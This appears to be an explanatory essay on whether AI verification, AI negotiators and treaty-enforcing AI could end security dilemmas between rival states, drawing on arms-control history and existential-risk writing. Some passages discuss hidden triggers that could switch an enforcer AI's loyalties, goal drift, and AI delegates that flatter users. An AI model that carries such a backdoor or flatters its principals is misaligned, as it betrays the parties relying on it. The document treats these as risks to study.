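# AI verification and binding commitments as a lasting end to security dilemmas

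## Why rival states arm and cannot bind themselves

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so both arm even if neither wants to attack. Political scientists have studied it since the early Cold War to help explain why countries that would prefer peace still spend heavily on weapons and sometimes go to war. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that advanced AI could end the dilemma for good by cheaply checking what each state is doing and holding each to its promises. Whether that could work depends on what stops rivals from trusting each other.

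### The security dilemma

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described the problem under that name at the start of the nuclear arms race. He traced it to anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above the states, not general disorder. Groups that live side by side without such an authority have to worry about attack. Even if none of them is greedy, each gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely secure, the competition never ends.

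Jervis (1978) worked the idea out in detail in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain depended on imports and needed a fleet that could keep the sea lanes open. Any fleet that could do that could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a large fleet, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them, and Jervis thinks they were partly right.

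A shared interest in peace does not free states from the security dilemma. Jervis borrows Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters eat well if they all hold their posts, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to chase rabbits himself. For states, the stag is mutual disarmament, and the worst outcome is to be disarmed while others are armed. Unlike the hunters, states also face the problem that leaders who sincerely want to preserve the status quo "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path", because minds and governments change.

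The security dilemma is much more severe when attack is easier than defence. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with fifty cents of defences. The rival adds a dollar, the state adds fifty cents, the rival's next addition is smaller still, and the race dies out with both sides fairly secure. If attack is cheaper than defence, each reply has to be larger than the last. Waiting also becomes dangerous in a crisis, because whoever strikes first will probably win quickly. European leaders in 1914 mistakenly believed that attack had the advantage, and that belief was enough to set their armies racing to mobilize. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that defence was stronger.

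It matters too whether a state that arms for defence looks different from one that arms for attack. Fixed fortifications cannot advance into anyone's territory, so a state that relies on them can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a rival that starts buying something more mobile gives warning. Most weapons are harder to classify. Tanks led the German thrust through the Ardennes in 1940, and a well-placed French tank reserve would have been the best means of stopping it. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

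| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close, largely because its leaders believed this. | The dilemma remains but is milder, and careful states can live with it. This fits most of history. |
| **They look different** | States can arm without menacing each other, but aggression may still pay. An aggressor's purchases give warning. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

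### Why bargains fail

Explaining why states arm does not fully explain why they fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) objected that the usual accounts of anarchy and the security dilemma leave out the strangest thing about war, that every side suffers losses. Whatever settlement a war ends in, the two sides could have agreed on it beforehand and avoided those losses. An explanation of war between states that weigh consequences therefore has to show what kept them from finding the deal.

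A small calculation shows how much room there normally is for a deal. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side suffers losses worth 0.1. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A should accept any share above 0.5, and B should accept any division that leaves it more than 0.3, so A's share must be below 0.7. Both states therefore do better with any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than they would by fighting.

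In general, if p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war, this bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. It exists whenever both costs are positive. A higher p shifts the range without closing it, so a strong state can demand more, but strength alone gives it no reason to prefer fighting to a deal.

The result assumes that leaders do not seek risk and that the prize can be divided. Fearon admits that real disputes often look indivisible. In the quarrel that led to the Franco-Prussian War, no doubt nobody considered having the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns. He attributes this mostly to domestic politics, since states can usually even out a deal with money or other concessions. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Even when a prize cannot be divided,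 there are arrangements that both sides would prefer to fighting, but neither side can be trusted to keep to them. That leaves two main reasons why rational states fail to settle within the bargaining range: private information and the commitment problem.

Private information is what a state knows about its own forces, or its own willingness to fight, that its rival does not. Suppose A thinks it would win a war with probability 0.8, while B puts its own chances at 0.6. If each expects fighting to lose it a tenth of the prize's value, A will demand at least 0.7 of the prize and B at least 0.5, which together exceed the whole. Rational leaders who shared what they knew should reach the same odds, but each also wants a good deal and so has a reason to exaggerate. In Fearon's model, talk that carries no penalty does not lower the risk of war. If A demanded less whenever B sounded resolute, every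 B would sound resolute and A would learn nothing. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but three days earlier the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Signals that a bluffing state would be reluctant to send, such as mobilizing troops, are more believable, but they work partly because they create a real risk of war.

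States also have reasons to hide their strength. On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and a good plan, and might have won concessions by revealing them. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about their army, and explaining the plan could have ruined it. Verification schemes face the same obstacle, because evidence that convinces a rival may also help it attack.

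A commitment problem arises when a party cannot make others believe a promise because it will later have reason to break it. This can cause war even between states that know everything about each other. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on the other to keep it.

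The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose A has a 0.75 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.45 chance if B does, with the same costs as before. A will keep the peace only if its share is above 0.65, and B only if A's share is below 0.55. No division satisfies both, although both would prefer some divisions to war if somebody could enforce them. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this extreme. He thinks it more plausible that they narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept, and so make other problems worse.

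Fearon thinks preventive war is more common. Suppose state A is growing stronger. It would promise not to exploit its future strength, since the promise might save it from attack today. But once it is stronger, it will have an incentive to demand more, and state B knows this. B may therefore fight while its odds are still good, even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept. German leaders in 1914 had roughly this worry about Russian growth, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, only that it made Berlin more willing to risk one. Powell traces both preventive wars and the gunslingers' predicament to large, rapid shifts in power.

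### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People hope AI could address both of these causes of war. Better verification would reduce private information by letting rivals see each other's actual forces and programmes. Binding commitments would hold states to promises they have reason to break. But a system that counted every missile correctly would not measure a government's will to fight, which is also private information. Verification alone would also not stop preventive war, which can break out between states with no secrets from each other.

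Jervis wrote that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a rival will not turn aggressive later and arm. He still thought inspection was valuable when each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to, because inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers.

People who work on arms control also distinguish monitoring, verification and enforcement, which people run together in everyday speech. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a political-level judgment on whether a party is meeting that obligation. Enforcement means attaching penalties to a breach or making it impossible. Under the agreements Ifft describes, inspectors in the field do not judge compliance; they may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation".

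The dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows that monitoring can succeed without the parties agreeing on whether a treaty was broken. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place large radars of this kind on the edge of their territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected one under construction in the wrong place. It judged the radar to be a breach, raised it in the two countries' joint commission in 1983, and reported its finding the next year. The Soviet Union rejected the finding. It argued that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and suggested a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk.

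*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that the treaties between the two powers created no independent body to settle disputes or compel compliance. A dissatisfied party could argue, negotiate or withdraw. The Soviet Union eventually admitted that the radar violated the treaty and returned to compliance, but the radar had little military value, so giving it up did little to weaken Soviet security. Podvig and Woolf conclude that resolving such disputes depends mainly on whether both governments still want arms control. The two sides never resolved a later dispute over a Russian cruise missile that the United States said broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

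AI could do any of these jobs, and the choice matters a great deal. An AI verifier would examine evidence and report whether the parties were keeping an agreement, but it would have no power to punish them. An AI enforcer would have the power to make them keep it, possibly with weapons. In 1983, a flawless AI verifier would have added little to what Washington already knew about the radar. It might have made the finding harder for Moscow to dispute, but it would not have made Moscow dismantle the radar.

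### The time of perils

The idea of permanent peace particularly appeals to people who study existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. Some estimates of that risk are very high, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. The time of perils hypothesis is the view that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. Writers often credit it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilizations on many planets gaining the power to destroy themselves, after which some learned to limit that power and others perished.

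Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think the danger is great and that reducing it now has astronomical value probably need to rely on the hypothesis that the danger will fall and stay low. If it stayed high, a later catastrophe would soon cut off the future that today's efforts had saved. He finds the hypothesis poorly supported. A lasting end to great-power rivalry would give its defenders a reason to expect risk to fall and stay low. The great powers hold the largest nuclear arsenals, and fear of a rival gives a government a motive to hurry a dangerous technology or refuse limits on it. But the peace would have to last an extremely long time. Thorstad grants that institutions founded today might last several centuries, but doubts that they or their successors would survive for millions of years.

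The most ambitious view is that AI could keep rival states cooperating for centuries and permanently reduce existential risk by monitoring cheaply, making promises verifiable and enforcing agreements. A more modest view is that AI would make agreements easier to check and keep, but states would still compete and some agreements would still fail. Sceptics expect rivalry to continue despite better verification, because states would still guard secrets, doubt each other's future intentions and seek a decisive lead.

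## The case that AI could make peace between rivals permanent

### AI police for billions of years

*The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that humanity will always face some risk of extinction because old threats linger, new ones keep appearing, and dangerous technologies keep getting easier to obtain. It estimated that humanity could expect to last about another 8,200 years. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI and existential risk, disagreed in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022), giving seven reasons to think that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, if civilization survives that long.

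Most of Shulman's reasons have little to do with rivalry between states. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would protect them from dangerous diseases. Neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter. Economies that made most things locally could regrow after a disruption, and space colonies would survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, would block threats from misaligned AI. The seventh reason, the one that bears on war, is that advanced technology would make stable policies possible, so that "the same AI police systems enforce treaties banning WMD war for billions of years" (WMD means weapons of mass destruction). Shulman added that the world would probably end up in some stable situation, "bouncing around until it does". The EA Forum reference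 entry *Time of perils* quotes his list as the case that the dangerous period would last only a few centuries.

If the world keeps changing and could enter a state that it will never leave, it will probably do so eventually. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains why. Suppose the chance of entering such a state is 5% each century. The chance that the world is still unsettled after n centuries is then 0.95 to the power n, which is about 60% after ten centuries and under 1% after a hundred. The world could stay unsettled forever only if the chance of settling shrank quickly towards zero, and in that case something about the world would already have become stable.

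We can't tell from this reasoning which state the world will settle into. Extinction is also permanent, and a global dictatorship might be. If the 5% consists of 2% for an enforced peace, 2% for a dictatorship and 1% for extinction, the chance that the world eventually settles into peace is two in five. Over a longer period, the world is more likely to settle into one of these states, but that state is no more likely to be peace.

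One reader objected that bad actors with misaligned AI might still create an extinction risk of 1–5% per century. Shulman answered that rogue AI is dangerous today because it has so much room to grow, since the Solar System could support trillions of AI systems for every living human. Once aligned systems had filled that room, they would vastly outnumber any rogue. On war between states, he referred back to his seventh reason, that states could make binding treaties to renounce war and AI systems that the parties had jointly built or inspected would enforce them. A further reply, apparently also his, put the remaining risk at around one in a million per century, excluding the possibility that our world is a simulation that somebody could switch off.

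Shulman was describing AI enforcers, not AI verifiers. But his forum comment was too short to explain how an AI police force would stay faithful to a treaty for even one century.

### How an AI could keep an agreement for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* supplies most of that explanation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goal might be to keep decisions democratic, honour a particular religion or enforce a ban on certain weapons. They argue mainly that this is feasible and say much less about whether anyone will do it.

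The argument begins with the problem of recording a goal. A written treaty preserves its makers' words but not what they would have said about cases they never considered. Nobody can know what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise, because they wrote down too little. AGI would allow people to store a mind as well as a text. This might be a whole-brain emulation (a detailed digital copy of a human brain) or an AI that had spent a long time discussing the treaty with its negotiators, including many odd cases. When a dispute arose, the institution would start up a fresh copy and ask for a ruling. If Washington and Moscow had meant the same thing in 1972 by the periphery of a country, such an interpreter could have told them what it was.

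The stored mind must also stay the same. Computers make occasional random errors, which can be corrected by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If three machines hold the same piece of data and each has a 1% chance of corrupting it before the next check, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000. With five machines, that falls to about one in 100,000. Calculations can be protected similarly if several machines perform each part and pass on the most common answer. The extra computation is manageable, because a calculation of w steps then takes a number of steps proportional to w log w. This assumes that errors affect the copies independently. A meteor that hit a computer would ruin everything inside it, so the institution would keep copies in distant places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

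An AI's goals could drift even if they were stored perfectly. An AI that enforces a weapons ban has to learn about new weapons and ways of hiding them, and this learning might change its goals even if every calculation is correct. Engineers may find a way to keep an AI's goals separate from its knowledge, but human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions, and the same may be true of AGI.

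*AGI and Lock-in* offers several remedies. Operators could reset a system to a well-tested state after each short task, which would give it little time to change. If a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced one and veto anything catastrophic. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and take a majority vote. If some argument always made the copies disagree, a cautious institution could refuse to consider it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophical and technological progress to prevent new dilemmas.

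Voting among copies of an AI enforcer corrects only random drift. If a persuasive argument moves every copy in the same wrong direction, adding more copies won't correct the error. Supervisors that had not heard the argument might catch the change, but they might also overrule an enforcer that had learned something true and important about a new weapon. An institution can avoid this choice by stopping all change, but rival states would then have to accept a ban on progress as well as war.

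Jervis worried that leaders cannot bind their successors. An AI that does not age needs no successor, and *AGI and Lock-in* treats this as an important break with the past. It cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would add little stability, and preventing coups would add more. A coup usually needs soldiers or officials to join it or stand aside. If AI systems aligned with the institution did their jobs, plotters would have nobody to recruit, and a popular uprising would face a far stronger opponent.

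Foreign conquest has ended many other regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. A worldwide institution would have no foreign enemies unless it met an alien civilization. Natural disasters would also pose little threat. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight for years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power in the meantime.

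But this degree of security depends on an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic dominance. It would watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space. No arms inspectorate has ever had close to that much power.

*AGI and Lock-in* directly addresses war between states in a short passage that it labels speculative. It suggests that states willing to compromise on their disagreements could jointly design AI systems that embody the compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. This could solve the commitment problem.

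Fearon's example of a rising state shows how. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but A will later have a 0.8 chance of winning a war, and a war costs each side 0.1. B can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting now. If it waits, A will accept nothing less than 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which leaves B with 0.3 at most. Setting aside what each side receives in the meantime, B does better to attack. An enforcer could hold both states to a permanent division of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, which gives each more than the 0.4 it could expect from war today. But once A had grown, it could expect 0.7 from fighting B, so it would have good reason to break the agreement. The enforcer therefore has to be strong enough to stop A at the height of its power.

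Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could simply stop changing. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and would give this a probability of at least 20%.

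They also accept that nobody has solved the alignment problem. A dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version of it, because human-level AI would be enough. It could also run slow and expensive checks while banning less careful competitors. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world.

Their conclusion also depends on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create the institution and give it the power to defend itself. They think reaching that agreement is a much larger obstacle than paying for the institution. States might find it easier to agree first to an arrangement meant to last a few decades, then extend it to centuries as the technology improved and they became surer of what they wanted.

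### Why rivals might hand over their weapons

An optimistic answer to whether rival powers would ever agree grew out of a suggestion by Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, that AI could end Thucydides traps. The term, named after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, refers to the danger of preventive war between an established power and a rising one.

On this view, the contest between states could end for good in two ways. AI might make economies grow so fast that one state outgrows the others and dominates them. But if nobody can tell which state will win, they all have a reason to let their AI systems negotiate a settlement. Each state would give up its ability to use force in return for a guaranteed share of the future, and an AI enforcer would hold the weapons.

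The appeal of such a bargain depends on uncertainty about who would win. If two states have equal chances of winning control of everything, in a contest that would destroy a tenth of it, each can expect 0.45 of the original total from the contest, while an equal split guarantees each 0.5. The split is more attractive still to a state that would rather be sure of half the world than gamble on all or nothing.

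finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, compares deals of this kind to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. People often advise against fixing important decisions before the arrival of very advanced AI, on the grounds that everyone will understand more later. For some deals that advice is wrong, because once everyone knows who has won, the winner no longer has a reason to share.

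Even states whose goals cannot both be met could make a deal. They could hold a lottery, with odds that reflected their relative strength, and avoid the damage of a war. They would still need an enforcer to make the loser accept the result. Such a deal would be impossible only between states that valued each other's losses for their own sake, because they would not want to avoid the destruction.

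States have created authorities to enforce cooperation among themselves before. The American states gave control of armed force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for cooperation that common institutions could enforce. Neither precedent is very close, because the American states were not rival great powers and the European countries kept their armies. No global institution has ever had both the trust of the great powers and enough force to bind them.

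Supporters think an AI could earn that trust because there could be strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. Leaders would not have to understand every detail of the settlement. By then, they would rely every day on AI systems to run much of their armies and economies, and those systems would explain why the deal was a good one. Leaders would not need to trust the AI completely either, since one who expected a rival to outgun him within months might accept an agreement with obvious flaws.

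Shulman told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that in a world with thousands or millions of robots per person, a state whose armed forces did not depend on AI would be close to disarmed. If governments automate their forces, they will have to decide which orders the machines should refuse and how the machines should resist illegal reprogramming. An AI that served several states would also have to refuse to break their agreement for any one of them. Shulman conceded that it is currently very difficult to rule out a hidden trigger that would switch an AI's loyalties, and called for research on the problem.

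The first settlement could be small. Supporters expect limited agreements to grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly, because states that had found acceptable terms would rather give up force permanently than leave the balance of power open to challenge. This is one of the weaker steps in the argument, since a state that expects to be much stronger in ten years has a reason to sign the small agreement now and put off the large one.

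Supporters admit that the bargain could fail in other ways. A government might use the new commitment technology to bind itself to refuse any deal. AI systems might be unable to check each other well enough, since every method of checking must itself be checked. Supporters reply that verification only has to be good enough to make a deal look better than the alternative. Negotiations might also take so long that one state gains a decisive strategic advantage before they finish. And a settlement would reflect the distribution of power when the parties made it, so it could keep bad rulers in power as firmly as good ones.

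Timing may be the most serious difficulty. Powell traced preventive war to large, rapid shifts in power, and advanced AI would probably make such shifts larger and faster. Supporters hope the rising stakes will also push governments to negotiate, but a frightened government might attack before its rival pulled ahead. The peaceful outcome therefore depends on AI helping states make binding deals before it gives one of them a chance to dominate the others.

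### The argument in numbered premises

The whole case needs seven premises. Those marked "feasibility" are about what people could do, and those marked "likelihood" are about what will happen.

1. AI systems can preserve the terms of an agreement, and its makers' intentions for unforeseen cases, for as long as the parties want. (Feasibility)
2. Engineers can align an AI enforcer with those terms and keep its goals from drifting. (Feasibility)
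3. An enforcer with overwhelming power can stop every party from breaking the agreement, and can survive disasters, coups and rebellions. (Feasibility)
4. Rival states can satisfy themselves that the enforcer has no hidden loyalty to one of them. (Feasibility)
5. All this will become possible before the great powers fight a ruinous war or one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage. (Likelihood)
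6. Most of the great powers will then prefer a permanent settlement to an open contest, and will agree on its terms. (Likelihood)
7. The settlement will ban the wars and weapons that threaten humanity's survival, and will not itself be a catastrophe. (Likelihood)

If all seven are true, rivalry between states permanently stops being a source of existential risk.

The detailed engineering arguments about storage, drift and coups concern only feasibility. They would apply equally well to a lasting dictatorship, because the same methods could preserve almost any goal. The premises about likelihood have much less support, mainly the reasoning about bargains under uncertainty and Shulman's expectation that the world will settle into some stable state.

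Even if each premise had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all seven would have only about a 48% chance of being true together. Shulman's conclusion does not depend on all seven, since his other six reasons might lower the risk without a grand settlement between states. He thinks civilization is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state of some kind, and that this chance is enough to make its life expectancy very long.

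## The case that AI would improve agreements without ending rivalry

The more modest view, that AI would improve agreements between states that remain rivals, requires far fewer premises than the claim that AI would bring permanent peace. Cheaper verification and better-chosen terms would let these states sign agreements they cannot reach today. Each agreement would limit one kind of weapon or activity for some years, after which the parties could renew it, change it or let it lapse.

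Arms control has usually meant cooperation between states that remain rivals. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it as military cooperation between "potential enemies" to make war less likely, less violent and less costly to prepare for. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

Current proposals for arms control are modest. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that rebuilding the old treaty system is unlikely to work now that there are three nuclear "peers", and looks for smaller measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept. Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China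 Manage AI Risks* (2026) discusses one such measure, a channel for the two governments to talk about AI incidents. It is modeled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987 and still keep open around the clock. Such a channel would not limit weapons, but it would give each government a quick way to explain an accident.

### What AI monitoring does now

Satellite images show most clearly what AI monitoring can already do. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The timing of an echo depends on the exact distance to the ground. If a truck drives across a field between two passes, the echoes from those passes no longer match along its tracks. Analysts used this method to find the tracks of military vehicles near Yelnya in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine. A long enough series of images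 can reveal movements of a few millimetres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, uses such a series to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear sites.

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) demonstrates an algorithm that finds aircraft in radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, and sorts them by type. The result is impressive, but negotiators can't learn from a demonstration at one base how often the algorithm would miss a bomber or mistake a decoy for one, or what it would cost to watch every base all year.

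Human analysts have made some of the biggest discoveries. Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* that researchers using public sources found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Silos are hard to hide because digging one of the American type leaves about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. AI would mainly help by keeping up this kind of search everywhere at once, with people checking whatever it flagged.

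AI could also help analyze data that inspectors already collect. The treaty banning nuclear tests has a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, which the nuclear policy specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) cite in *Trust, but P(verify)* as an example of entirely remote verification. Software that better distinguished explosions from earthquakes would improve that network without giving anyone new access to a rival's territory. Better software for reviewing footage from the cameras inspectors install in nuclear plants would have much the same benefit.

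An agreement about AI itself is harder to check by satellite. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spotting new data centres by satellite as highly feasible within a year. But analysts probably could not tell an AI data centre from any other kind in the images, and might not even be able to tell it from a factory. Infrared images would help somewhat, since a data centre that runs constantly may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, but they would not show what the computers were calculating.

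### Replacing inspectors with satellites

Morić and Korda designed their scheme for a Russia that refuses to let inspectors in. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, including 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads each, and would resume exchanging data. They would also actively help each other's spy satellites, going beyond states' long-standing promise not to interfere with them. Morić and Korda call this arrangement "cooperative technical means".

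To check a silo, the inspecting side would choose it and set a time, and the host would open its door as a satellite passed over. Commercial satellite images can show the inside of an open silo or submarine launch tube, but not always clearly enough to identify what is there. In one image of a submarine, five bumps might be missile canisters or seals to keep water out. The best American spy satellites take images about three times as sharp, as analysts worked out after President Trump tweeted a classified photograph in 2019. Morić and Korda think that resolution would be enough in good weather, especially if the host painted its missile covers in distinctive colours and put radar reflectors in empty silos. A host could try to load a missile between satellite passes, but loading a large Russian missile takes about twelve hours, so satellites passing more often than that would probably detect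 it.

Other weapons need other tricks:

- **Bombers** would carry large codes on their wings or fuselage. An AI algorithm would count them in radar images whatever the weather, then call in a sharper optical satellite to read the codes once the sky cleared.
- **Warheads** would sit exposed on the missile for a few minutes after the host removed its nose cover. A satellite could count them but could not tell a real one from a decoy, so the count would only give a maximum.
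- **Storage sites** would have compacted sand or metal chains across their access roads, so that every truck left a trace. AI would alert the inspectors to unusual changes.

Most of this verification depends on the host state's cooperation, and AI mainly saves labour. Morić and Korda accept that the scheme would at first be less likely to catch cheating than one with on-site inspectors. Today's satellites do not monitor any site continuously, so a state could probably move a few warheads undetected.

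Those who argue that remote monitoring works point out that in January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its part in New START, the US State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. This shows that American officials trusted their satellites and other intelligence, but since they found no large violation, it does not show that they would have caught one.

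The agreement could be informal, with no fixed term, and either side could leave without legislative approval. That would make it easier both to sign and to quit.

### Catching breaches in time

By the usual standard, verification is adequate if it would reveal a breach before it mattered militarily, while the other side still had time to respond. It need not catch every breach, and no monitoring system will. Morić and Korda in effect apply this standard when they say satellites would detect any "strategically meaningful break-out".

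Even weak monitoring can meet this standard if cheating has to be large to be useful. Suppose a state secretly loads extra missiles, and its rival has only a 5% chance of noticing each one. The rival will probably miss the first, but its chance of noticing at least one rises to about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) by the twentieth missile and about 95% by the sixtieth. These figures assume that the chances of noticing each missile are independent. If the cheating state has found a way to fool the satellites every time, loading the sixtieth missile may be no riskier than loading the first.

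How much cheating matters depends on how many weapons the agreement allows. Sixty hidden warheads would change little between states with 1,550 each, but could be decisive if both had cut their arsenals to 50. Adequate verification is therefore much easier for limits than for abolition. Verifying an agreement on AI might also be very hard. If one secret training run could produce the forbidden capability, inspectors would have to catch that run and could not wait for a pattern of violations.

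How much verification is enough is partly a political choice. New START's negotiators settled on 18 inspections a year, and Morić and Korda see nothing special about that number. Panda and McKeon warn against basing the choice on the worst case. The more dangerous a technology is, the harder it is for governments to put frightening scenarios out of mind, as American planners found with the fear of a Soviet first strike. If governments can't see what a rival has, these fears can lead to expensive preparations. On this view, imperfect monitoring is worth having because it lets governments plan with information rather than fear alone, and it would keep some of that value even if the agreement collapsed.

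Better AI analysis makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets a rival infer more about secrets the agreement was never meant to expose, as Daley (2026) points out in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*. If the parties withhold information to prevent this, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more checks.

### Help with bargaining and disputes

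Rivals also miss good agreements because nobody finds the right terms, or because they expect to quarrel later over what the terms mean. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up work on AI tools for these problems, including automated negotiators and AI arms inspectors that a state could trust not to leak its secrets. It adds that sufficiently robust systems might enforce some parts of a treaty. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how several such tools might work and how far off they are.

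In an automated negotiation, each party would tell its own AI delegate what it wanted. The delegates would then deal with a neutral AI mediator, which could hear both sides' private information without passing it on and search for a deal both would like. This could help with Fearon's problem of private information, because a state that confides only in the mediator reveals less to its rival. But states would still be tempted to exaggerate. Forethought notes that, according to known impossibility theorems, lying to the mediator will sometimes benefit a party unless the parties give up many good deals.

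People can already try negotiating through AI delegates on small matters, such as where to set the office thermostat. High-stakes negotiations need a level of security that Forethought thinks is impossible today. Nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve its user's real interests either, and it may just tell the user what they want to hear.

Cheap arbitration by AI would begin before anyone signed. An AI adjudicator would read the draft, check its interpretation with both parties and flag unclear terms. If a dispute arose, it would gather records, question each side, simulate a debate between reasonable points of view and explain its decision. Either party could pay for another review, and eventually for one by a human. Forethought thinks current language models can do basic versions of these steps. But the models may lack the judgement that important cases need, they handle conflicting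 digital evidence about physical events badly, and nobody can yet verify that they are neutral. Rulings would also be harder to enforce against states than against companies, which are subject to courts. No court could have made Moscow accept a ruling on the Krasnoyarsk radar.

The tool closest to arms control is confidential monitoring. Two parties would agree on a list of questions and hire an AI auditor to answer them. The auditor would examine one party's data, ask for anything that seemed missing, and report its answers to both parties, with its confidence that nobody had misled it. It would then delete the data. Forethought considers this harder than the other tools because the most useful versions may need extremely high reliability. It suggests starting with legal and financial audits, and expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses.

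The same tools would also help groups whose cooperation harms others. Companies that fix prices have a commitment problem because each would gain by secretly undercutting the others, and coup plotters have one because any of them might inform on the rest. Forethought warns that confidential coordination could enable price-fixing, crime rings and coups, and that tools for making binding promises could also make threats binding and set off a race to extort. It still expects some versions to do more good than harm, but calls this an open question.

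### When politics opens the way

Even excellent verification tools will go unused if governments don't want an agreement. Panda and McKeon acknowledge that nuclear verification has sometimes had to wait for technology, but they think the main obstacles have been political, both domestic and international, and expect the same with AI. By contrast, the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* credits nuclear agreements largely to technology, on the grounds that adversaries could not trust each other's promises until they could check them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are closer to the middle in *Verification for International AI Governance*, writing that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it.

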